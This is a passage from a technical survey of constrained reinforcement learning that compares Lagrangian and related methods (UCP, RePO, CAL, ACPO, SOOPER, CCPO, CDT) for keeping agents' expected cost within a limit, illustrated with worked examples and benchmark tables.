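As with a limit of 0, the excess is never negative, so it can never lower the multiplier for this constraint. UCP allows an average excess of one millionth, so the multiplier can fall slowly when no episode exceeds the limit. On CarGoal1 with an allowance of 0, the agent earned a reward of 26.2 with this tolerance and 13.3 without it.

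UCP reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them. On CarPush1, 13.0% of its episodes exceeded the limit, by an average of 10.9. The average excess over all episodes was 1.4, compared with 11.4 for UCP-NA. UCP's improvement also reduced reward. On the 12 navigation tasks other than the circle tasks, it earned between 42% and 91% as much reward as UCP-NA.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires also report that UCP beat older methods by a large margin on the navigation tasks. Much of that advantage seems to come from UCP's networks and training procedure. On CarPush1, PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.4, while UCP earned 11.3 and UCP-NA earned 13.9.

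### How agents spend an allowance

The ordinary Lagrangian penalty subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward for every unsafe step. If the penalty applies only to unsafe steps beyond the allowance, an unsafe step within the allowance adds nothing to the expected penalty unless it makes a later violation more likely.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires observed that their trained running robots tended to exceed the speed threshold early in the episode, quickly use up the allowance and then run safely. They don't explain why the robots do this. Discounting is a plausible reason, since it makes early reward count for more, and the robots gain nothing from allowance left unused at the end of an episode.

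The extra speed often earned the robots little or no extra reward. With an allowance of 0, the UCP agent on Ant earned a reward of 3,290 at an average cost of 0.9. With an allowance of 25, it earned 3,089 at an average cost of 24.8. The difference in reward could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra unsafe steps helped. Moghimi and Ávila Pires suspect that running fast and then switching to a safer speed makes the robot's movement unstable.

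On most navigation tasks, the allowance does buy something, because the robot can take more direct paths. The same CarGoal1 agents earned more when they started with a larger allowance:

| Allowance | Reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 30.1 | 2.2 |
| 15 | 32.2 | 6.4 |
| 25 | 33.3 | 11.0 |

The first 5 units added 3.9 to the reward, while the last 10 added only 1.1. The average cost also stayed well below the allowance at the higher settings. A navigating robot can't predict exactly how many unsafe steps lie ahead, so it must hold some allowance back to avoid exceeding the limit in a bad episode.

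A running robot has more control over its speed, and so over its cost. On Swimmer, UCP's cost averaged 24.1, and none of its 5,000 test episodes exceeded 25. An agent that can control its cost precisely can therefore come close to its limit every time, even when the limit applies to each episode.

### Harmful answers and very safe ones

Limiting the average cost causes a similar problem in language models. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies a common training setup in which one model scores each answer for helpfulness (the reward) and another scores it for harm (the cost). An answer is harmful if its cost is above 0. An earlier method, SafeRLHF, uses PPO-Lagrangian to keep the average cost at or below 0.

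In Safety Gym, a perfectly safe episode can offset at most 25 units of excess, because cost can't be negative. A language model's answers can have costs far below 0, so a very safe answer can offset much more harm. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two answers have costs of −10 and 5. Their average, −2.5, meets the constraint even though one answer is harmful. They call this "safety compensation".

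One test used a model whose average cost was already below 0 although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the average constraint didn't make the model any safer. This would be expected from the multiplier update, which shrinks the penalty while the average is below the limit.

Their alternative, rectified policy optimization (RePO), averages $\max(0, C)$ instead of $C$, just as UCP counts only the excess. It trains the policy on the helpfulness of every answer in a batch and adds a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, only for the unsafe ones. In the example, the two answers count as 0 and 5, so $\lambda$ rises in proportion to their average, 2.5. The ordinary update would lower $\lambda$ by the same amount. Under RePO, $\lambda$ never falls, but it has a fixed maximum.

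Peng and colleagues trained two small language models, Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B, and checked their answers with the cost model and with GPT-4:

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | SafeRLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SafeRLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
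| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

(GPT-4 judged answers to a different set of prompts, so the last two columns aren't directly comparable.)

SafeRLHF's average cost was far below the limit of 0, but 9% of Alpaca's answers and 23% of Llama's were still unsafe according to the cost model. RePO reduced those shares to 4% and 9%, and its answers were more helpful.

The Alpaca result is the clearer evidence that the new penalty reduces compensation, because the two average costs are close together. On Llama, RePO lowered the average cost by much more, so part of the improvement may come from the model being safer overall. One weakness of the Alpaca comparison is that the researchers used a published SafeRLHF model instead of training their own. RePO also falls short of its theoretical goal of making every answer safe, since GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of its answers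 unsafe.

### Errors in the estimated cost

Even the average cost may exceed the limit, because training can only estimate it. If training holds the estimate at a limit of 25, and the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the true expected cost is above 25 about half of the time.

For the two-route robot, an estimate of average cost from 13 episodes has a standard deviation of about 7. If the agent keeps that estimate at the limit of 25, its true average cost would be above 32 roughly one time in six. With 1,300 episodes, the standard deviation would be 0.7, but the true average would still be above 25 half of the time. More data therefore makes the violations smaller, but reducing how often they happen requires a target below the limit.

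Errors in estimating cost are worse when they all go in the same direction than when they vary. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian measure cost in new episodes from the current policy. Off-policy methods such as SAC-Lagrangian also learn from stored experience generated by earlier policies. They rely on a critic, a network that predicts how much cost will follow from an action, and Wu and colleagues show that it tends to underestimate this cost.

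The bias can arise even if the critic is right on average. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 25, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 5 too high or 5 too low with equal probability. In three out of four cases, at least one estimate is too low, and a policy that minimizes estimated cost chooses an action whose cost is underestimated. The estimate for the chosen action therefore averages 22.5. With ten such actions, it would average almost exactly 20. The critic also uses its estimates for later states to learn about earlier ones, so the errors can build up.

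A constant error in the reward critic does little harm, because the policy update depends only on how actions compare with each other. But the multiplier update compares the estimated cost with a fixed limit. If the limit is 25 and every cost estimate is 10 too low, training settles at an estimated cost of 25 and a true cost of 35. The running total can't correct this error because the measured excess is zero.

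To check the estimates, Wu and colleagues ran SAC-Lagrangian's current policy for 100 episodes at a time and compared the measured cost with the critic's prediction. On both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated cost, and the agent kept to its limit poorly. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes the same weakness in off-policy methods with PID control, which can't make up for a wrong cost estimate.

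The benchmark results of Moghimi and Ávila Pires are also weak evidence for the critic's role. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was above 25 on seven of the 16 navigation tasks, compared with 11 for SAC-Lagrangian and 14 for TD3-Lagrangian, which are both off-policy. The evidence is weak because many of these excesses are small and the algorithms differ in other ways. Underestimation may not be limited to off-policy training. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies it as the main cause of constraint violations during training, in methods with and without a multiplier. The paper's remedy is an extra cost, based on a memory of past experience, that discourages the policy from returning to high-cost regions.

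Wu and colleagues instead train several cost critics from different random weights and estimate the cost as the average of their predictions plus $k$ times the standard deviation. If five critics predict 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26, the average is 22 and the standard deviation is 2.8. With $k = 0.5$, the estimate is 23.4, which is within a limit of 25. With $k = 2$, it is 27.7, which is over the limit, so the multiplier rises.

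The full method, conservative augmented Lagrangian (CAL), combines this with a quadratic penalty on the estimated excess. Without the extra term for disagreement, it violated the constraint much more often, and on PointButton2 and CarButton1 it never found a policy that met the limit. A very large $k$ reduced reward.

The correction works only if the critics' estimates differ when they are wrong. Early in training on PointButton2, the corrected estimate still did not exceed the true cost, which Wu and colleagues attribute to unsafe events being too rare for the critics to learn from. Later in training, the critics' estimates differ less, the correction shrinks, and CAL's training cost moves closer to the limit.

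## Ways to keep cost below the limit

CAL's safety margin shrinks as its critics come to agree, so it doesn't keep cost below the limit permanently. A designer who wants a lasting margin can simply train with a lower limit. If an expected cost of 25 is acceptable but the two-route robot trains with a limit of 20, it takes the shortcut in 40% of episodes and its cost settles at 20. (Whether cost below an acceptable limit is worth reducing is a separate question.)

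### A tighter limit

The lower limit reduces the robot's reward from 8.0 to 7.6. In general, the loss depends on the safest policy available. Suppose that policy's cost is $\xi$ units below the limit and the designer wants a margin of $\kappa$. Giving the safe policy a weight of $\kappa/\xi$ in a mixture with the best permitted policy provides the margin, so the loss is at most $\kappa/\xi$ times the difference in their rewards. For the robot, this bound is 5/25 of 2, or 0.4. The loss is smaller if the last units of cost bring less reward than the first.

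The same trade-off appears in language models. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a model on human preferences under several cost limits. A looser limit made its answers more helpful but also more harmful. The paper treated the limit as a setting to tune and chose 1.495 because it gave a good balance between the two.

In theory, a margin helps even a designer who is content with a cost of 25. The standard proofs allow an average violation that shrinks during training but never quite reaches zero, and a margin can cancel it. With a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.001, the robot that jumps between its routes averages a cost of 26 over its first 100 batches. Lowering the limit to 23 reduces that average to 24, but the robot still takes the shortcut in 48 of the batches, each with a cost of 50.

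In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) used this idea to build an algorithm that provably comes within $\epsilon$ of the best permitted reward with zero violation. The number of samples it needs grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving $\epsilon$ takes about four times as many. For the best earlier method with zero violation, the number grew roughly as $1/\epsilon^5$, so halving $\epsilon$ took about 32 times as many. The proof is for finitely many states and actions, and it assumes a simulator that can start from any of them. The algorithm returns an average over training, so the guarantee doesn't cover the individual policies during training.

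The margin has to be at least as large as the violation it should cancel, but smaller than $\xi$ so that some policy is still strictly within the new limit. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) sets the margin equal to $\epsilon$ and trains for a number of updates proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. The average violation shrinks as one over the square root of the number of updates, so after that many updates it is about as small as the margin. The loss of reward is also proportional to $\epsilon$, so the margin doesn't change how fast reward approaches its optimum. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* (2022) uses the same argument for a broader class of objectives, and *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the approach to state spaces that are too large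 for a table.

To keep each individual policy within the limit, a designer can combine the margin with an algorithm whose last iterate converges. If the limit is 25 and the target is 23, every policy is within the limit once cost stays within 2 units of the target. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) tested this in simulation with a regularized method and an optimistic one, using a margin of 0.1 in the paper's own units. After a finite amount of training, the individual policies of both methods did not violate the constraint.

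These proofs contain constants that nobody knows for a neural network on a robot task. A practical margin could instead be based on the noise in the measured cost. With 13 episodes per estimate, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 7, so keeping it at 18 instead of 25 reduces from one half to about one in six the chance that the true cost is above 25. The robot's reward falls to 7.44. Averaging over 130 episodes reduces the noise, so a target of about 23 gives the same protection, with a reward of 7.8.

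### A limit of zero

The tightest possible limit is zero. The multiplier can then never fall, because cost can't be negative. If the two-route robot starts with a multiplier of 0 and a step size of 0.001, two batches on the shortcut raise the multiplier to 0.10. The robot then takes the detour forever, so its cost stays at 0 and its reward at 6.

This works only because the detour has a cost of exactly 0. If the safest policy still had an average cost of 2, the multiplier would keep rising forever, as it does whenever no policy can meet the limit. After 10,000 batches it would be above 20, or 250 times the value at which the routes score equally, and reward would hardly affect the policy.

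A very large multiplier can also make learning unstable. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) describes this in the reverse problem, where the agent minimizes cost while keeping reward above a minimum. The multiplier there applies to reward and can grow very large before the agent has learned its task. To address this, the paper rescales the reward and cost terms so that their weighted sum stays bounded, much as Stooke and colleagues did by dividing by $1+\lambda$.

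Even when a safe policy exists, the agent may not find it. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) constructs a one-step problem in which the network that predicts cost fails to detect an unsafe action. The policy gets no signal that another action would be safer, so it stays unsafe while the multiplier grows without bound. This can happen at other limits too, and lowering the limit only makes the multiplier grow faster.

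*AutoCost* (2023) tested zero and negative limits. A negative limit is meant to leave a margin below zero, but no policy can meet it because cost is never negative. CPO came close to zero violation with a limit of −0.1 and reached it with a limit of −1.0, but its reward dropped significantly because CPO ignores reward when it can't meet the limit.

For PPO-Lagrangian, negative limits had no more effect than a limit of zero. The multiplier's growth depends on how far the cost exceeds the limit. At a cost of 10, lowering the limit from 0 to −1 raises the excess only from 10 to 11, so the multiplier rises only slightly faster. *AutoCost* concludes that changing the limit can't bring Lagrangian methods to zero violation and redesigns the cost function instead.

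A small positive limit at least lets the multiplier recover, though slowly. With a limit of 1, it takes 49 batches without any cost to undo the increase from a single batch at a cost of 50. For similar reasons, Zhang and colleagues relaxed ALaM's limit for each state from 0 to 0.1, to avoid overly conservative policies.

### A standing price on all cost

A designer can also penalize every unit of cost by a fixed amount, whether or not cost is near the limit, and add the ordinary multiplier to that penalty. In code, this only requires setting the multiplier's minimum to the fixed penalty instead of zero.

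For the two-route robot, adding a fixed part to the multiplier either removes all cost or changes nothing. If the fixed part is above 0.08, the detour is always better, so cost falls to 0 and reward to 6. If the fixed part is 0.05, the shortcut is still worth taking, so cost rises to the limit and the adjustable part settles at 0.03. The multiplier then totals 0.08, as before.

A fixed penalty per unit of cost is more useful when the agent has several ways to incur cost. Suppose the robot can also take the narrow gap between hazards, which adds 3 units of reward and 10 units of cost. The cost limit is again 25.

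| Fixed price per unit of cost | Best behavior | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.08 | gap always, shortcut 30% of the time | 25 | 10.2 |
| between 0.08 and 0.30 | gap always, shortcut never | 10 | 9.0 |
| above 0.30 | neither | 0 | 6.0 |

A fixed penalty of 0.10 per unit of cost removes the 15 units that bring the least reward and keeps the 10 that bring the most. The penalty sets the minimum reward that each unit of cost must bring. A tighter limit of 10 would have the same result here, but the designer would have to know that only 10 units meet that minimum.

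A fixed penalty weight brings back the guesswork that constraints were meant to remove, because the right weight depends on the task, the size of the rewards and how well the robot has learned. For example, if the robot learned to drive the shortcut faster, a weight of 0.10 might no longer keep it on the detour.

It is possible to calculate a price that is certainly high enough, but it is of little practical use. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives how large a multiplier must be for any reduction in cost to take priority over reward:

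$$\lambda > \frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{T} H_\Delta\, P_{\min}}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward per step, $T$ the number of steps, $H_\Delta$ the smallest difference between two cost values, and $P_{\min}$ the smallest nonzero probability of reaching a particular state at a particular point. With a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99, 1,000 steps, a cost difference of 1 and a probability of 0.01, the multiplier must exceed 230 million. A multiplier that large would give the agent almost no incentive to learn its task.

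However, a wrong guess for the fixed penalty is less dangerous than it would be without a constraint. If the fixed penalty is too low, the adjustable penalty makes up the difference and cost still settles at the limit. If it is too high, the agent loses reward and may learn more slowly, as the agents with fixed multipliers did on Button and Push.

### Limits that adapt during training

Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, change the limit according to what the agent has learned. Their method (ACPO) starts with a limit above the one the designer wants and alternates between two stages:

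1. Maximize reward while keeping cost within the current limit.
2. Minimize cost while keeping reward at least as high as in the first stage. The cost reached becomes the new limit.

Suppose the two-route robot starts with a limit of 45 and learns a policy with a reward of 9.2 and a cost of 45, but 5 units of that cost come from grazing a hazard, which earns no extra reward. The second stage removes those 5 units and lowers the limit to 40. Taking the shortcut 80% of the time is then the lowest-cost way to earn 9.2, so alternating the stages again brings no further improvement.

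At this point, a feedback rule moves the limit a fixed fraction of the way towards the desired value. With a fraction of one half and a desired limit of 25, the robot's limit falls from 40 to 32.5 and then to 28.75. After each change, the algorithm looks for the smallest change in the policy that meets the new limit, then resumes the two stages. If the policy has become too cautious, the same rule raises the limit.

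ACPO removes wasted cost but still steers the agent towards the limit. With several constraints, its second stage ignores any cost that is below its desired limit.

Ma and colleagues compared ACPO with other methods on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25 and five seeds per task:

| Task | ACPO reward | ACPO cost | PPO-Lagrangian reward | PPO-Lagrangian cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Goal 1 | 26.5 | 26.9 | 20.7 | 21.0 |
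| Car Circle 1 | 14.0 | 24.3 | 13.1 | 151.6 |
| Point Goal 1 | 22.4 | 26.7 | 23.3 | 33.5 |
| Point Circle 1 | 27.1 | 1.1 | 24.8 | 92.0 |

ACPO's costs were much more consistent, but two of the four were above the limit. The researchers count a cost as better the closer it is to 25, whether above or below. They therefore rate ACPO's 26.9 on Car Goal 1 above PPO-Lagrangian's 21.0, although PPO-Lagrangian was the only method compared that met the limit on that task. ACPO stayed far below the limit on Point Circle 1, but this seems to be because it failed to find a better policy, since CPO earned a reward of 32.7 there at a cost of 12.9.

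The results on a four-legged walking robot are more favorable. The robot had to follow speed commands under eight cost limits of 2 each, of which only three mattered in practice. All methods met every limit. ACPO's normalized reward was 0.93, compared with 0.85 for IPO and 0.81 for PPO-Lagrangian. ACPO's cost for abrupt changes in motor commands was 1.44, compared with 0.29 for PPO-Lagrangian, so it earned more reward partly by using more of its cost allowance.

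Lowering IPO's cost limit on a fixed schedule gave a reward of 0.86. The reward was high early on and then dropped somewhat as the limit tightened, whereas ACPO's second stage protects the reward already achieved.

The second stage could keep cost lower if the designer set the minimum reward directly. If a reward of 7 is enough for the two-route robot, the lowest-cost policy takes the shortcut 25% of the time and has a cost of 12.5. But then reward settles at its minimum, for the same reason that cost otherwise settles at its limit.

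### A limit for every state

Average cost can also fall below the limit if the limit applies to each situation separately. Suppose the shortcut has no cost in half of all layouts and a cost of 50 in the other half. Under an ordinary limit of 25, the robot can take the shortcut every time, for an average cost of 25 and a reward of 10. If the expected cost must be at most 25 in each layout, the robot can take the shortcut only half of the time in the dangerous layouts, which lowers its average cost to 12.5 and its reward to 9.

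The average falls because safe layouts can no longer offset dangerous ones. In the dangerous layouts, cost still settles at 25. Complementary slackness applies to each state separately, so either a state's multiplier is zero or its expected cost is at the limit.

### Switching to a trusted policy

Another approach is to prevent violations while the agent acts, without waiting for a multiplier to change its behavior. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) assumes the designer already has a cautious policy that meets the limit, for example from a simulator or recorded data. Its method, SOOPER, lets the agent explore but switches to the cautious policy when continuing would risk too much cost.

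Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the action and the trusted policy chooses every action after it. The agent may take the action only if the total is below the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and the agent has incurred a cost of 12. If the estimate for its next action is 9, the total is 21 and the agent may take the action. If the estimate is 14, the total is 26 and the trusted policy chooses the action instead.

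SOOPER computes the estimate with a learned model of the environment and adds a margin wherever the model is uncertain. In practice, it trains several neural networks and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. The margin is therefore large in unfamiliar situations and shrinks as the robot collects data.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost is within the limit in every episode of training. The plain Lagrangian method lacks this guarantee because its multiplier rises only after a violation. But the guarantee covers only expected cost, so the actual cost of an episode can still exceed the limit.

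The proof also relies on strong assumptions. The trusted policy has to be safe in every environment that is plausible under the initial model. The environment's dynamics, reward and cost have to be smooth, with known bounds on how abruptly they can change. The model's uncertainty has to cover its true errors, which a set of neural networks doesn't guarantee.

On five simulated tasks, SOOPER kept average cost within the limit throughout training. It matched or exceeded the final reward of every competitor that also met the constraint. SOOPER was also used to train a small remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tires. Over five runs on the real car, it met the constraint throughout and roughly doubled the trusted policy's reward.

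The quality of the trusted policy affects learning speed as well as safety. In a navigation task with an unusually small goal, a handwritten policy that only brakes the robot kept it safe, but the robot learned more slowly than with a trusted policy that could already reach a larger goal.

SOOPER still gives the agent a reason to use its allowance. The agent practices in the learned model with no penalty on cost. A practice run ends when the trusted policy would take over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would earn. An unsafe step therefore matters only if it brings the takeover closer. In an ablation on two tasks, cost fell for the standard version but stayed high for agents whose practice runs didn't end this way.

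As the model improves, the pessimistic margin shrinks and the trusted policy takes over less often. Wendl and colleagues prove that the agent's reward approaches that of the best permitted policy. They assume that this policy has a cost strictly below the limit, though possibly by a tiny amount. This assumption fails in a finite CMDP with a binding limit, where every optimal policy has a cost of exactly $d$ by the boundary optimality theorem. The failure makes little practical difference, because some policy just under the limit gets almost as much reward. SOOPER should therefore approach the limit from below and end up close to it whenever using the allowance increases reward.

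## What the behaviour shows about learned policies

SOOPER and the Lagrangian methods tend to bring cost close to the limit when more cost means more reward. The policy itself may treat the allowed cost as something to use up, or this may be true only of the procedure that trained it. The two possibilities lead to different predictions about what the agent does once training stops.

### Raising the limit partway through training

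If the limit determines where cost settles, changing the limit should change the cost. Stooke and colleagues tried this on two Safety Gym tasks, raising the limit after 5 million steps, or about 375 batches. They raised it from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1, and cost rose in both cases.

The task and its rewards stayed the same, so this is better evidence than a table of final costs, where an agent may be near its limit by chance. But the results are learning curves without figures for the cost each run settled at, so they show the direction of the response more clearly than its size.

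Suppose the two-route robot has settled at a cost of 25 with a multiplier of 0.08, and the designer raises the limit to 35. Cost is now 10 under the limit, so with a step size of 0.001 the next update lowers the multiplier to 0.07. This makes the shortcut the better route, and the robot gradually takes it more often. When cost reaches 35, the multiplier is still below 0.08, so cost overshoots the limit. If the swings die out, the multiplier returns to 0.08 and the robot takes the shortcut 70% of the time.

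Other researchers have used this response to collect data. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) required recordings of robots at many different levels of cost, so the researchers trained PPO with PID control and gradually raised the cost limit.

None of this shows whether the policy or the training loop is responsible, because training continued after every change.

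### Policies that take the limit as an input

An ordinary Lagrangian agent needs retraining for each new limit. Some newer agents receive the limit as an input, so a user can change it after training.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collected experience at limits of 20, 40 and 60. They then tested the trained policy at 13 limits from 10 to 70, ten of which it had not met in training. Their method, CCPO, first learns to predict how much reward and cost will follow from an action under any given limit. For each limit it then calculates a multiplier $\lambda$ and favors actions according to the weight

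$$\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r - \lambda\, Q_c}{\eta}\right),$$

where $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the predicted future reward and cost, and $\eta$ controls how strongly the policy prefers the best actions. Finally, a single network learns to imitate the resulting behavior at every limit.

The comparison included two ordinary Lagrangian methods that simply received the limit as an extra sensor reading. The table gives the average amount by which cost exceeded the requested limit:

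| Task | CCPO, all limits | CCPO, unseen limits | SAC-Lagrangian with limit as input | DDPG-Lagrangian with limit as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball Circle | 0.59 | 0.83 | 5.32 | 2.81 |
| Car Circle | 1.60 | 1.49 | 12.18 | 14.48 |
| Drone Circle | 0.32 | 0.47 | 13.24 | 19.62 |
| Drone Run | 0.23 | 0.33 | 8.66 | 11.33 |
| Ant Run | 3.13 | 3.25 | 8.47 | 23.69 |

CCPO's excesses were small compared with the average limit of 40 in these tests, and they were hardly larger at limits not used in training. The two Lagrangian methods did much worse, so giving a policy the limit as an input isn't enough to make it stay within that limit.

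The measure counts only cost above the limit, so a robot that never moved could get a perfect score. CCPO's rewards make it unlikely that it scored well by staying still, and Yao and colleagues report that its performance varied smoothly with the limit. But the averages can't show how closely its cost approached each limit from below.

Yao and colleagues also tried blending policies trained at neighboring limits, for example giving equal weight to the policies for 20 and 40 when the limit was 30. This worked fairly well for the ball and the car but poorly for the drone. With blended TRPO-Lagrangian policies, the average excess on Drone Run was 48. Doubling the number of training limits from three to six reduced it only to 30. (Choosing one of the two policies at random for each whole episode would give an average cost of exactly 30 if the policies themselves cost 20 and 40.)

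### Asking for a certain cost

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) learns only from recorded episodes (offline learning). At each step, the network receives the reward and cost still to come in the episode and learns to predict the action the recorded robot took. After training, the user enters a target reward and a target cost. The program subtracts the robot's reward and cost from these targets at each step, so the network always receives the amounts that remain.

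The reward and cost targets can conflict. Suppose a user asks for a reward of 100 at a cost of 10, but the best recorded episode within that cost earned 80 at a cost of 8. The researchers add a copy of this episode to the data and label it with the requested 100 and 10, so the network learns to imitate the best safe episode when a request is impossible. Without these relabeled copies, cost exceeded the limit on all five test tasks, by 35% to 89%.

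At a limit of 10, networks trained on recordings had average costs between 4.5 and 8.8. When the researchers varied the target, actual cost was strongly correlated with it and stayed below it. Once the target exceeded the highest cost in the recordings, actual cost levelled off because the network had no examples of higher-cost behaviour to learn from.

*Constrained Decision Transformer* also tested Lagrangian methods on the same recordings, with PID control of the multiplier. Their final costs ranged from 0 to 3.9 times the limit. An offline method can't run its policy to measure cost, so the multiplier responds to an estimate that may be biased. Learning from recordings causes other problems too, but this spread fits the idea that cost settles at the limit because a feedback loop measures and corrects it.

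Several successors handle limits that change after training. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a wrapper for existing offline methods that switches between policies at deployment. Across different limits, it behaved safely on a larger fraction of tasks than competing methods.

*CORMA* (2026) handles several limits at once. For each limit, a separate network predicts how much reward is realistic with the remaining allowance. Another network weighs these predictions to set the reward target, so the user doesn't have to guess it. All ten tasks in the experiments had limits on driving too fast and on either collisions or leaving a safe zone, and eight also had limits on driving too slowly. The highest cost, measured as a percentage of its own limit, averaged between 89% and 98%. The other costs may have been much lower, because this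 measure includes only the highest.

The researchers also tested combinations of limits that the agent had not seen, on one drone task. *CORMA* kept all three costs within their limits even when the combination was far from those in training, while competing methods exceeded the limits by larger amounts as that distance grew.

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theorem about when cost should follow the request. For an idealized CDT with unlimited data, it states

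$$c^* - J_C \;\le\; K\,\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right) H^2.$$

$c^*$ is the average requested cost, $H$ is the number of steps and $K$ is a constant. $\varepsilon$ is the largest probability that a step has an unusual outcome. $\alpha$ is the smallest probability that a recorded episode from the same starting point matches the requested reward and cost. With 1,000 steps, an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million and an $\alpha$ of 50%, the bound is $4K$. If $\alpha$ is only 1%, the bound is $102K$, which is too loose to be useful for a cost limit of 25. A request for high reward at low cost can therefore fail when the data contain few episodes that achieved both.

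As written, the inequality limits only how far cost can fall below the requested level. The paper describes it as a general bound on the mismatch between the two, but a safety guarantee would need to limit how far cost can rise above the requested level.

### An allowance or an exchange rate

A policy that settles at its cost limit may have learned to aim for that limit. It may instead have learned only a trade-off between reward and cost, which the training loop sets by adjusting the Lagrange multiplier until measured cost meets the limit.

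For ordinary Lagrangian agents, the evidence favors the exchange rate. In Stooke and colleagues' algorithm, the policy's inputs are the robot's sensors and internal readings, and the cost limit appears only in the rule that sets the multiplier. The limit affects the policy's weights through training, but the policy has no access to the limit itself and can't compare it with the cost incurred so far.

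Agents can also end up at the same cost when they train without a limit. In experiments by Spoor and colleagues, agents trained with a fixed multiplier did so on two tasks. The researchers used the limit to choose the multiplier, but the agents had no limit to aim for during training.

OmniSafe's results for running robots also suggest that the policies had not learned to seek cost for its own sake. Many of the robots left most of their cost limit unused when using the rest would have brought little extra reward.

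"Exchange rate" is a slight simplification. When two routes score equally, as they do for the two-route robot at a multiplier of 0.08, the multiplier doesn't determine how often the robot takes each one. The policy keeps the split it had at the end of training.

CDT comes closer to treating a cost allowance as a target. In the idealized version, the network favors actions likely to lead to exactly the requested reward and cost. Suppose the recordings contain two kinds of episode with the same starting point and a reward of 80, one with a cost of 10 and the other with a cost of 40. If a user requests a reward of 80 and a cost of 40, the network imitates the episodes with a cost of 40. An ordinary Lagrangian policy with a positive multiplier would favor a cost of 10, because the other 30 units bring no extra reward. Using an allowance as a target can therefore add cost without increasing reward,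 although actual cost stayed below the target in the CDT experiments.

An agent that can see its remaining budget doesn't have to spend it. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) counts a state as safe if the lowest future cost that any policy could achieve from it is within the remaining budget. From every safe state, at least one action keeps a safe outcome possible. For the two-route robot, a budget of 25 rules out the shortcut, which costs 50. A budget of 50 permits the shortcut, but the robot has a reason to take it only if it brings more reward.

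### Freezing the policy and changing the floor

Stopping training and moving the robot to a floor with more hazards can test the two readings. A policy that aimed to use an allowance of 25 would change its behaviour until its average cost was 25 again. An ordinary policy has no mechanism for making this correction, because the multiplier is not part of the policy and stops changing when training ends.

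That doesn't mean cost must rise. The outcome depends on what the frozen policy has learned. It may have learned a habit, such as taking the shortcut half of the time whatever the shortcut looks like. Or it may have learned to judge each route from its sensors and take the shortcut only if that brings at least 0.08 of reward per unit of cost. If the shortcut still earns 4 more than the detour, but its cost changes, the average costs are:

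| Cost of the shortcut | Policy with a fixed habit | Policy with a fixed exchange rate | Policy that keeps to an allowance of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| 50 (as in training) | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 25 |

In the middle row, the routes are equally good at the fixed exchange rate, so the policy still takes the shortcut half the time, as it did in training. When the shortcut becomes twice as dangerous, a robot acting from habit incurs double the cost, while a robot with a fixed exchange rate avoids the shortcut entirely. When the shortcut becomes slightly safer, the robot with a fixed exchange rate takes it every time and its cost rises to 40, so a frozen policy can exceed its cost limit even though the floor has become safer.

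A real network would probably act partly from habit and partly by trading reward against cost at a consistent rate. Its training limits how well it can assess unfamiliar hazards, and it may be unable to avoid some of them on a crowded floor.

Safety Gym is well suited to this test. Its tool for building environments can change only the number of hazards between training and testing. This would be cleaner than training a robot on PointGoal1 and running it on PointGoal2, which has more hazards but also penalizes hitting vases. PointGoal1 has a vase that the robot can hit without any cost, so a jump in cost on PointGoal2 might come only from vases that the robot never had a reason to avoid. Ray and colleagues did not divide their floor layouts into training and test sets, but they point out that the tool supports it.

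Every ordinary evaluation is a milder form of this test, because the layout changes with each episode. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested an ordinary Lagrangian agent on CarPush1, and about 40% of its episodes exceeded the limit. If the agent had been managing an allowance in each episode, its costs should have varied little between episodes. A variant that saw its remaining allowance, but trained under a limit on average cost, did only slightly better. This is weaker evidence than moving the agent to a more hazardous floor would give, because the layouts came from the same distribution as in training and some of the spread may come from randomness in the policy.

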